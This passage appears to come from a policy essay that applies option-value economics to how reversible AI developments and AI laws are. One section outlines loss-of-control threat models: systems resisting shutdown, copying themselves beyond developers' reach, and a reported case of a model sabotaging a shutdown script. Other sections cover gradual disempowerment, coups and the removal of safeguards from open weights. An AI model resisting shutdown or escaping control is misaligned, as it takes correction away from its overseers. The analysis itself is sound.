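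The agency therefore has to apply the inequality B < p × H × L × R to each part of its plan separately. No finding would make the agency regret the first 20 points, so p is zero for them and delay only postpones the benefits. For the next 10 points, p is the chance that the best share proves to be 20%, and delay may be worthwhile.

Prevention can also be hard to reverse. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the risk of emitting too much against the risk of spending money on pollution controls that can't be recovered if the controls turn out to be unnecessary. In Kolstad's model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, society can't relax its emission controls from one period to the next, which makes extra precaution today a mistake. An AI law that requires companies to build expensive compliance systems might have a similar effect.

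Kolstad also tested both kinds of irreversibility in a model of economic growth. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) reports no significant stock effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases. It suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A government worried about sunk costs may therefore still have a reason to act early with a temporary measure.

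### When scientific progress justifies more prevention

Gollier and colleagues asked whether economics could support the precautionary principle. They compared two societies with the same beliefs about a possibly toxic product, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it. The principle would gain some support if the society that expects to learn more should take at least as much preventive action today as the other.

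In their model, people consume c₁ of the product in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the first amount remains harmful, and each harmful unit causes damage x, which scientists may be able to estimate better before the second period. Welfare in the second period is

v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

where v is a *utility function*, which converts consumption into wellbeing.

The prospect of learning has two opposite effects on current consumption, c₁. People will be able to consume more later if the product proves fairly safe and less if it proves dangerous. This makes them better off on average, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But their later consumption also becomes more uncertain, because it will depend on what scientists find, and people who prepare for uncertainty will therefore consume less now.

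The strength of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. The strength of the second depends on *prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much extra a person saves when her future income becomes more uncertain. Learning justifies more prevention today only if

**P ≥ 2A**

The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage has only two possible levels, or if the utility function belongs to a standard family. The best-known members of that family have the same γ at every level of consumption w, so A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w. The condition then reduces to γ ≤ 1, the same threshold Epstein found for saving.

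This condition is demanding, because many people would refuse a coin toss that would either halve or double their consumption. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the historically high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. If γ is above 1 and the damage is reversible, the prospect of learning favours less prevention. If the damage is irreversible, the irreversibility favours more prevention while the prospect of learning still favours less, so the overall effect is unclear.

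In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues, damage per unit is either 1.15 or 0.8, and 90% of first-period consumption remains harmful. They vary how much scientists will learn, with and without the constraint that society can't reduce the stock faster than it decays.

| γ | Effect of learning on first-period consumption, without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | Falls further, from 10 to less than 2 |
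| 1 | No effect | Falls once learning is good enough for the constraint to matter |
| 2 | Rises | Falls at some levels of learning and rises at others |

The table shows how learning changes the best level of consumption, not how high that level is. Solving the model's equations for γ = 2 without the constraint gives first-period consumption of about 2.9 if scientists will learn nothing and about 4 at the highest level of learning. Both are well below the 10 that a society with γ = 0.5 would choose if it expected to learn nothing. A very risk-averse society may have good reasons to limit its use of a dangerous technology, even though the expectation of better science may not be one of them.

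These results also help to explain why learning made little difference in some well-known climate models. Gollier and colleagues point out that many of these models assumed γ = 1, which removes the effect unless the irreversibility constraint binds. The findings were used to support modest emission cuts, but they may have resulted largely from the choice of utility function.

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, replaced Epstein's condition, which concerns a derived function that is hard to interpret, with a necessary and sufficient condition on the basic elements of the model. They found that the effect of learning is generally ambiguous, and identified all the kinds of model in which the effect is clear. These include the classic models, so results from those models are a poor guide to other models.

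Aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, may be another reason for early prevention. Gollier and Treich list it in *Precautionary principle* alongside the irreversibility and precautionary effects. It could matter for AI, where experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster, but it is a separate argument from the value of keeping options open.

### A single release and a growing dependence

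Publishing a model's weights is close to the all-or-nothing case. A company can't usefully publish a third of the weights, and it can't recall them afterwards. Epstein's proof for all-or-nothing choices holds for any attitude to risk, so the threshold at γ = 1 is irrelevant here. If the company would learn just as much without publishing, the prospect of learning is never a reason to publish sooner, although large losses from delay may be.

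Gradual dependence on AI is more like the build-up of a pollutant, but only while people can still change course at an acceptable cost. The lakes that Fisher and Hanemann describe show how that ability can be lost. If a town stops discharging nutrients into a lake early enough, the trout may eventually recover, but if it stops too late, another species may have replaced them, and they may not return even when the water is almost as clean as before.

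The tax agency could reach a similar point when the last people who know how to do the work without AI leave, because nobody would remain to train their successors. Close to that point, another year of automation may make the change permanent rather than add a small amount to a stock, so the prospect of learning again favours restraint. But the agency may not know how close it is. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that changes lower in the food chain, such as the growth of algae, may give early warning of what will happen to the fish. The share of cases that the agency's staff could still handle unaided might give a similar warning.

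## Which AI developments are hard to undo

A company or government needs a value for R, the chance that nobody can reverse an early step, to apply the inequality to a real decision. The word "irreversible" is little help, because people seldom say what they mean by it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 scientific papers that made substantive use of the idea and found that three quarters never defined it.

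How hard an AI development is to undo depends on how narrowly we describe it. Sunstein points out that if a government builds a highway in May, nobody can use the land for anything else that month, but a later government can still remove the highway. Similarly, a company can't take back the answers its chatbot gave on Tuesday, but it can withdraw the chatbot on Wednesday.

### Four tests

*Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) defines irreversibility for a particular party, which may be one person or all of humanity. A change's effects must last at least as long as that party does, and the party must be unable to acquire the means to undo them. The change must also destroy something the party has reason to think irreplaceable, or create something without an equivalent.

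Few AI developments meet so strict a standard. Since R is a matter of degree, it is more useful to ask four questions:

- How much would reversal cost?
- How long would it take?
- How much would it restore?
- Who could do it?

Sunstein suggests thinking of the first as a continuum. People can often restore damaged land, at a cost that ranges from modest to prohibitive.

The second question needs a stated timescale. Buhr and colleagues distinguish changes that are irreversible over some period, such as a human lifetime, from changes that nothing could ever reverse, such as extinction. They cite climate research that separates a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. For AI, the relevant period may be much shorter. If a company takes two weeks to withdraw a model, that is fast compared with passing a law, but slow if criminals are using the model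 to attack hospitals.

On the third, Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that a remedy may exist but not be enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

The last question can have different answers for different people. Pols and Romijn give the example of 99-year land leases that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors. The country will still exist when the leases end, but the farmers who used the land will have died by then.

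The answers can be combined into a value for R. Let w be the chance that someone reverses the step after learning that it is harmful, s the share of the harm that reversal would prevent, and c the cost of reversing it. Putting these into the earlier comparison of waiting and acting gives

**R = 1 − w × (s − c/H)**

provided that reversal prevents more harm than it costs. Who can reverse the step determines w, while speed and completeness determine s.

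In the earlier example, delay costs 10, there is a 20% chance of a harm of 300, and L is now 0.5. Delay is worthwhile if 30 × R is more than 10. Suppose the company keeps the model on its own servers. If the model is harmful, there is a 90% chance that the company would withdraw it, which would prevent 90% of the harm at a cost of 15. R is then 1 − 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.05), or about 0.24, and 30 × R is about 7, so the company should release the model now. If it publishes the weights instead, it can certainly delete its download page at no cost, but this might prevent only 5% of the harm. R is then 0.95 and 30 × R is 28.5, so the company should wait.

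R is meant to be descriptive, so the four questions leave out the badness of the outcome, which belongs in H. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative.

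### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have two things in mind. One is the loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures. The other is the loss of something *incommensurable*, meaning that its value is different in kind from that of money or other goods. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as a wild river and still be no substitute for it.

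AI might cause the permanent loss of a language. Suppose that good machine translation leads the last speakers of a small language to stop teaching it to their children. A government could compensate the community, but this would not replace the language. Pols and Romijn treat the death of a language as irreversible for all of humanity.

Sunstein stresses that people constantly trade incommensurable goods against one another, so a good can be incommensurable without being infinitely valuable. He also points out that precautions can destroy irreplaceable things. If a regulator holds back a diagnostic system that works, some patients may die who would have lived. An analyst can still put a figure on H in these cases, but should also say what the figure stands for, because two losses of 300 may be very different.

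### The objection that every large change is irreversible

One objection is that keeping options open seems to mean delaying every large change, if all acts are irreversible in some sense and large changes are usually harder to undo than small ones. The same advice in the eighteenth century would have delayed the industrial revolution and much of the social and material progress since.

Large changes are often harder to reverse than small ones, but not always. A company can change the model behind a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and change it back within a day, while a laboratory worker who posts a dangerous file online has made a small change that nobody can reverse.

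R is also not the only term in the inequality. Delaying the industrial revolution would have prolonged poverty on an enormous scale, and L would have been close to zero for at least one of industrialisation's worst side effects, global warming. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius didn't publish his estimate of how much carbon dioxide could warm the planet until 1896, so people would have learned nothing about it from a ten-year pause in the 1780s. If they could have learned something useful by waiting, some delay might have been right. Industrialisation turned out well on the whole, but that doesn't settle what people should have done given what they knew at the time.

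The objection does succeed against arguments from irreversibility alone. Someone who wants to slow AI because its effects will be permanent still has to say what people would learn during the delay and what they would lose by waiting.

### Models that companies withdrew

A *hosted* model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can change it or switch it off for everyone.

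On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then became noticeably more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started restoring the previous version on 28 April and took about a day to finish. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them because they had become attached to the old model, and within about a day the company's head, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

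The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives these dates:

- 9 June: Anthropic released the model.
- 12 June: The US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them.
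- 1 July: Anthropic restored access.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirms the return, though the headline rounds the length down.

The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a stricter *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic claims the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but admits it also flags more harmless coding requests. The restored product was therefore slightly different from the one customers had lost.

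These cases support an R that is low for hosted models but above zero. Anyone who had found a software flaw with Fable 5's help in its first three days would still know about the flaw after the model was switched off. The suspension also did not remove the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension prevented only a small share of the harm in question.

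The return of GPT-4o also shows that a company able to withdraw a model may not want to, because its customers object. That lowers w. Money may matter too. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can choose between cheap, reversible patches and costly, less reversible changes of direction. In the model, debt doesn't affect the timing of patches but can distort the larger changes, up to a limit. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that financial pressure matters most for the releases that are hardest to undo.

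A developer can reverse the withdrawal of a model only if it has kept the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

### Published weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can make the model harder to find by no longer distributing them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible for the same reason. This is the best-supported judgement of irreversibility in AI, and it hardly depends on forecasts.

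A developer can't rely on built-in safeguards either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones, because users can retrain the model or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged these techniques immature, and users have already produced thousands of variants with the safeguards disabled. A company that finds a weakness in its safeguards after publishing a model can release a better version, but it can't make anyone switch.

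Publishing a model can also make other companies' models less safe. Attackers may be able to study the published model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models, which are harder to examine from outside.

Some of the harm may still be reversible. Many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, though it raises concerns about highly motivated malicious actors. Other people can also respond to misuse. If a published model helps criminals exploit a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker can repair the flaw. So s may be well above the 5% in the earlier example for some harms, even if no copy of the model is recovered, but close to zero for harms with no good defence.

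Permanence is also one of the benefits of open weights, because someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after hosted access ends. Users who missed GPT-4o, by contrast, had to persuade OpenAI to restore it, and Fable 5's customers had to wait for two organisations to agree.

A developer can move in steps towards publishing a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a range of choices from hosted access, through access for approved researchers, to fully open weights. Each stage lets the developer and outside defenders watch how people use the model before access widens further. Once the weights are out, watermarks hidden in them can help to trace modified copies but not to remove them from circulation, and people can defeat the watermarks with some effort.

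Giving outsiders a model's weights may be irreversible, even when access is restricted. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. Letting researchers use a model on the developer's own servers carries less of this risk.

### Stolen weights and the spread of know-how

Theft also creates copies that the developer can't recall. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. The developer may never discover the theft, and even a thief who promised to delete the files could not easily prove that they had done so.

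However, a government that steals a rival's best model would probably keep it secret, so far fewer people would have it than if it had been published. The government would also need chips and engineers to run the model at scale. Theft may be as permanent as publication, but its harm depends on who stole the model.

Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads through published papers, engineers who change jobs and the news that something works. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common claim that nobody can uninvent a technology. They found that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on judgement that designers acquire through practice and pass on in person. If a whole generation retired without successors, later designers would have to reinvent much of the work.

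Knowledge of how to build AI could be lost this way only over decades, and only if nearly everyone stopped working on it. Such a loss is also less likely because so much of the knowledge exists as working code that a newcomer can run. But when only a few dozen people know a secret training method, its developer can still keep it from spreading, though it can't make rivals forget the method once it has spread.

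### Chips sold abroad

Permission to export chips is easy to reverse. In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to get licences before selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. In July Nvidia announced the government would grant the licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Once chips have arrived, the seller can refuse repairs and later deliveries, but it can't take the chips back. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its products contain no "kill switch" that would let it disable them remotely. If a future chip had one, R would fall for the exporting government, but the purchase would become riskier for the buyer.

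A government can't recall exported chips, but they lose value as they age. Large technology companies typically write off their servers over about five or six years. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a chip delivered today will be worth an eighth as much, relative to new ones, in six years. A government that regrets a sale can therefore stop selling and wait. But the buyer could use the chips in the first year to train a model, and that model won't wear out.

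Refusing to sell chips may also be hard to undo. A country that can't buy foreign chips has a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and it is unlikely to close the factories if the exporter later agrees to sell. As Sunstein writes of climate policy, analysts have to compare irreversible losses on both sides.

### Dependence on AI

A firm that has replaced staff with AI can often reverse the decision, at least early on. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. In August it reversed the decision and apologised, after the staff's union challenged its claim that the system had reduced the number of calls. The reversal was easy because the affected employees had only just left or were still there. If the bank had waited two years, it would have had to recruit and train new people.

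Skills can decline even when nobody loses a job. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced the system and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. It also did not test whether the doctors recovered their skill with practice, which we would need to know to estimate R.

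In schools, pupils may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. A school can change its software in a week and reteach a topic in a term, but catching up is harder for pupils who have already left.

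A state may depend on a system it does not control. A ministry outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it overnight on 12 June 2026, and only Anthropic and the US government could have restored it. The ministry could have switched to another model, so its loss would have depended on how closely it had built its work around Fable 5.

Dependence can also become hard to reverse because decision-makers lose the will to reverse it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by the American judge Stephen Breyer, who observed that officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just started. A government that has spent ten years moving its records and staff to an AI system may keep the system despite evidence that would have persuaded it to stop in the first year. Pols and Romijn write that irreversible harm often weakens a community's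 ability to recover from later harm. For instance, an agency that has lost its experienced staff will cope less well when its AI supplier raises prices or fails.

### Loss of human control

In the cases so far, someone can at least attempt a reversal or limit the damage. People who warn about loss of control fear a development after which nobody could. The argument has four main premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that plan and act more effectively than people.
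2. Training will not reliably give those systems the aims that their developers intended.
3. A system with different aims will tend to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would prevent it from achieving them.
4. Some such system will be capable enough to succeed, for example by copying itself to computers that its developers don't control.

Sceptics can reject any of these claims. Developers may get better at training and testing models, so that dangerous aims are rare or easy to spot. A system may pursue a task without treating its own survival as important. Even a very capable system needs chips and electricity, which people can cut off if they act in time, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

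There is some experimental evidence for the third premise. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. But the researchers could end any run themselves, so the experiment does not test the fourth premise. That premise matters most for R, because a system that resists shutdown is still a reversible failure if people can unplug the machine it runs on. If no one can, w is zero and R is 1.

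Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI system escaping. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, competition will push organisations to use it, and those that keep people in charge will fall behind. Ordinary people will then have less influence over the economy, politics and culture, and losing influence over one will make it harder to keep influence over the others. Eventually they may be unable to regain it.

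One reply is that people would still own property and vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these rights would be enough, since they depend on institutions that would need people less and less. Another reply is that people could defend their interests with the help of AI systems that serve them faithfully. This would help most if they could afford systems as good as the ones companies and governments use.

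Countries that depend on oil revenue offer an imperfect comparison. Some governments that don't need their citizens' taxes have paid little attention to their citizens' wishes, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and kept them. This suggests that the outcome isn't inevitable and that institutions matter most before the dependence begins. A slow process also gives people time to notice, but each step may look reversible while reversing them all together keeps getting harder, as when a tax agency gradually lets its experts go.

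### Permanent power for one group or one set of values

AI could remain fully under human control and still produce an irreversible outcome, if a few people controlled it and could not be removed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their work would not need them. Before AI can do that work, countries can require several people to approve its most powerful uses, and require military systems to obey the law rather than one person. It is uncertain whether such safeguards would hold against a head of state or the head of an AI company.

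Past dictatorships have usually ended. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and subordinates reinterpret their orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, ask whether AGI would change that. Digital systems could avoid these problems. An institution could store a detailed record of its founding values in many places, correct any copying errors, and have AI systems consult the record whenever its meaning was unclear. It could also replace any system whose aims had drifted. Finnveden et al. conclude that such an institution could probably pursue the same aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

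This is a claim about what would be possible, not a forecast. It assumes developers can make AI systems reliably pursue chosen aims, which people worried about loss of control doubt. The outcome would also require more agreement, or more conquest, than the world has ever seen. A less complete version would still be serious. For example, an arrangement that lasted 200 years would be reversible on Buhr and colleagues' ethical timescale but not on their political one.

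Lock-in need not be bad, since people might want to make a ban on slavery permanent. But later generations would be unable to correct a mistake that the founders had not recognised. This loss is irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses, because it removes flexibility and because money cannot substitute for self-government.

Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Keeping the most capable models inside a few well-guarded companies makes theft and misuse less likely, but gives those companies, and the governments that can command them, more power. Publishing the weights spreads that power but can't be reversed. A government that considers only one of these risks may choose a policy that increases the overall risk.

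### How the cases compare

The times below assume that whoever could reverse the development wants to.

| Development | Who could reverse it | How fast | At what cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a hosted model | The developer, or a government that can order it to act | Hours or days | Lost revenue and disruption for customers | Strong: GPT-4o and Fable 5 |
| Publication of weights | Nobody, once copies have spread | Never, although the model becomes outdated | No payment could recover every copy | Strong for the copies, weaker for the harm they cause |
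| Theft of weights | The thief, but nobody could verify it | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate: leaks have happened, but successful spying is hard to observe |
| Spread of know-how | No single party | Decades, if nearly everyone stops | Loss of the useful knowledge too | Weak: an analogy with nuclear weapons |
| Delivery of chips abroad | The buyer; the seller can only stop supplying | About five or six years, as the chips age | Lost sales, and perhaps a new foreign competitor | Strong that the seller can't recall them, moderate on ageing |
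| A firm's dependence | The firm | Weeks at first, perhaps years later | Recruitment and training | Moderate for early reversal, weak for late |
| Loss of skill | Workers, pupils and their institutions | Unknown, probably months or years | Time for practice and teaching | Moderate that skills suffer, weak on recovery |
| A state's dependence on a foreign model | The foreign company and its government; the state itself only by switching | Days to switch a simple service, perhaps years for a complex one | A new supplier and rebuilt systems | Moderate: the Fable 5 suspension |
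| Loss of human control | Possibly nobody | Possibly never | Unknown | Weak: mostly theory, with some experiments on resistance to shutdown |
| Permanent rule by one group or set of values | Possibly only the group in power | Possibly never | Unknown | Weak: an argument that it is possible, not that it is likely |

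## Which governance commitments are hard to undo

A government will often need a law to prevent an irreversible step in AI development, and that law may also be hard to undo. Pollution policy likewise involves two irreversibilities, permanent damage and spending that nobody can recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that the first is a reason to act early and the second is a reason to wait. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, so it can recommend a policy too early or too late.

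### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers factories that emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of harm for every year it stays in the environment. In ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. A policy that permanently ends the emissions would cost $2 billion and bring benefits worth $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

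The government could instead wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm rises to $30. Waiting would postpone the cost and give the government an even chance of never paying it, but the factories would go on polluting. The table compares these two effects, first in the original example and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Saving from waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
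|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| The pollutant decays half as fast | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Adopt now |
| The government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of its cost | $0.726 billion | $0.824 billion | Adopt now |
| The harm will change to $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |

The third row matters most for AI law. If a government can recover enough of a policy's cost (here, more than about 75%), it should act early even though it may later reverse the policy.

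The last row shows what Pindyck calls a "good news principle". Waiting is more attractive here even though the worst outcome is worse, because a government regrets an early policy only when the problem turns out to be mild. The possibility that AI is far more dangerous than we expect therefore strengthens the case for an early law only if it raises the average expected harm, not if it just widens the range around that average.

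In both papers Pindyck finds that greater uncertainty favours delay. The economist Charles Sims also notes that sunk costs are often a larger irreversibility than permanent damage, and he names political inflexibility as one cause of the economic irreversibility. But Pindyck's result depends on damage that builds up slowly. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to a whole future course of spending, whereas a short delay adds only a little pollution. A short delay in AI policy might allow a company to publish a dangerous model, which would do its damage all at once. Pindyck also admits that assuming society can recover none of a policy's cost "may be extreme".

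### A law in the worked example

Suppose a government is considering a law that would require companies to get a licence before releasing a powerful model. The law has a 60% chance of being worthwhile, with a value of 100, and a 40% chance of being a mistake, with a value of −100. Passing it this year rather than next would prevent harm worth 10. If the law is a mistake, there is a 50% chance that waiting a year would reveal it.

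The same inequality, B < p × H × L × R, applies to the law. B, the protection forgone by waiting, is 10. The chance that the law is a mistake, p, is 0.4, and the loss if it is, H, is 100. L is 0.5, and R is the chance that nobody can reverse the law. The right-hand side is 20 × R, so the government should wait only if R is above one half.

Suppose that repeal would prevent 80% of the loss at a cost of 10, and that there is a 30% chance that legislators would repeal a law they knew to be a mistake. The earlier formula, R = 1 − w × (s − c/H), then gives R = 1 − 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.79. The right-hand side is 15.8, so the government should wait. If an expiry date raises the chance of repeal to 80%, R falls to 0.44 and the right-hand side to 8.8, so the government should pass the law now.

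The other irreversibility affects B. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, during the year of waiting, a company publishes the weights of a model that the law would have stopped, causing 300 of harm. This raises B by 15, to 25. Since 20 × R can't be more than 20, the government should pass the law this year even if no later government could ever repeal it.

### Rinehart's case for waiting

People who want AI laws soon often complain that the technology is moving faster than government. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that the gap can be a reason to wait. A regulator, like a firm with an investment opportunity, holds a real option, and part of the cost of a new rule is the loss of that option. The argument has five premises, the last of them implied:

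1. The choice is between legislating now and deciding later, not between legislating now and never.
2. Nobody knows yet which problems AI will cause, so an early law may address the wrong ones.
3. Waiting will show where the problems are.
4. Existing law can deal with harm in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, besides discrimination cases, consumer protection and the power to recall products.
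5. A government that passes a law now can't easily replace it with a better one.

Rinehart accepts that waiting harms companies by leaving them uncertain about the rules, which is why some lobby for federal legislation. But Rinehart thinks a poorly designed state law could leave them worse off than no law.

The first two premises are sound. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* supports the second: when regulators first become aware of a new technology, they lack the information that could settle how to regulate it.

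The third premise holds only if somebody collects the evidence. Companies have most of the information about how their own models behave, and a legislature that does nothing may learn little of it. A law that required developers to report test results and accidents would help legislators learn and be easy to repeal. The premise therefore counts against some AI bills and in favour of others. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) builds a whole strategy on this distinction.

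Existing law mostly applies after harm has happened. This may be enough for a biased hiring tool, because a court can order the employer to stop using it and compensate the people it rejected. It is much less useful for published weights, which no one can recall. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detecting a problem helps only if someone can still do something about it, and people who fear a loss of human control doubt that anyone could.

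Rinehart gives no evidence for the fifth premise, which the argument needs. If legislatures readily correct their mistakes, passing a law early rules out very few future choices.

### How long legislatures take to correct mistakes

The legal scholar Roberta Romano has the best-known evidence that they don't. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, gives three American examples in which Congress was slow to act even after many people had recognised a law's faults:

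- It took decades to repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933.
- It took eleven years to make fairly small changes to the accounting and bribery rules of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977.
- It took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

Laws are hard to repeal partly because the Constitution normally requires both houses and the president to agree, so any of them can block a repeal. But Romano chose these examples because she thinks the laws were flawed, so they don't show how often Congress corrects a bad law quickly. Agencies can also change their own rules without a new statute. Molk (2023) describes such rules as "in a constant state of flux", as regulators write them, remove them and write them again.

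Romano's work also raises a problem for Rinehart. Most major financial laws follow a crisis, when legislators feel they must do something and know least about what went wrong. They turn to proposals already written for another purpose. Romano (2024) reports data linking crises to legislation and finds that laws passed after crises have a significantly different regulatory impact from other laws. If AI law follows the same pattern, a legislature that waits for clear evidence of harm may end up legislating in a panic after a disaster, which would make the option to decide later less valuable.

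Technology law gives a more mixed picture than Romano's examples.

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them before passing the Act in 2024. They also wrote a fixed definition of an AI system into the text, replacing the draft's list of techniques, which the Commission could have updated. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

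The EU therefore took about eight months to postpone a central part of its best-known AI law. The delay hurt some firms that had already paid to comply, and job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection. But the EU kept the duties and changed their dates before most companies had to obey them. Repealing the duties after ten years would probably be harder, because thousands of compliance officers and auditors would depend on them by then.

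California's SB 1047 bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency could have changed a separate threshold for computing power, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research.

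There was no law to reverse, but the threshold shows that a rule can also fail while it remains in force. As training gets cheaper, a fixed dollar figure covers fewer of the models that legislators were worried about. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year after the veto, and it requires a state department to review its main definitions every year from 2027. If the stricter bill would have protected anyone during the year between the veto and SB 53, the public went without that protection.

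**The Audio Home Recording Act.** In 1992 Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to build in copying controls and to pay royalties on the machines and blank media. Winter and Bullock cite the Act as a failed attempt at anticipation, because people were soon copying music on personal computers, which it didn't cover. Congress has never repealed it. The Act shows that a statute can last for decades and do little harm if people adopt technology outside its scope, since it mainly burdened buyers of a few products that most of the market ignored.

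**The stop on genetically modified crops.** The EU approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a type of sweetcorn. Several governments had refused to approve any until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, although no law imposed the stop. While it lasted, American maize growers said they were losing about $300 million a year in sales, and the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization.

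The 2004 approval restored imports but not cultivation. Over the next two decades, European farmers grew only one modified crop on any scale, a maize that the EU had authorised before the halt in approvals. The halt lasted less than six years, but public distrust and national bans lasted much longer. It had never been a formal decision, so it had no expiry date and no agreed test for ending it.

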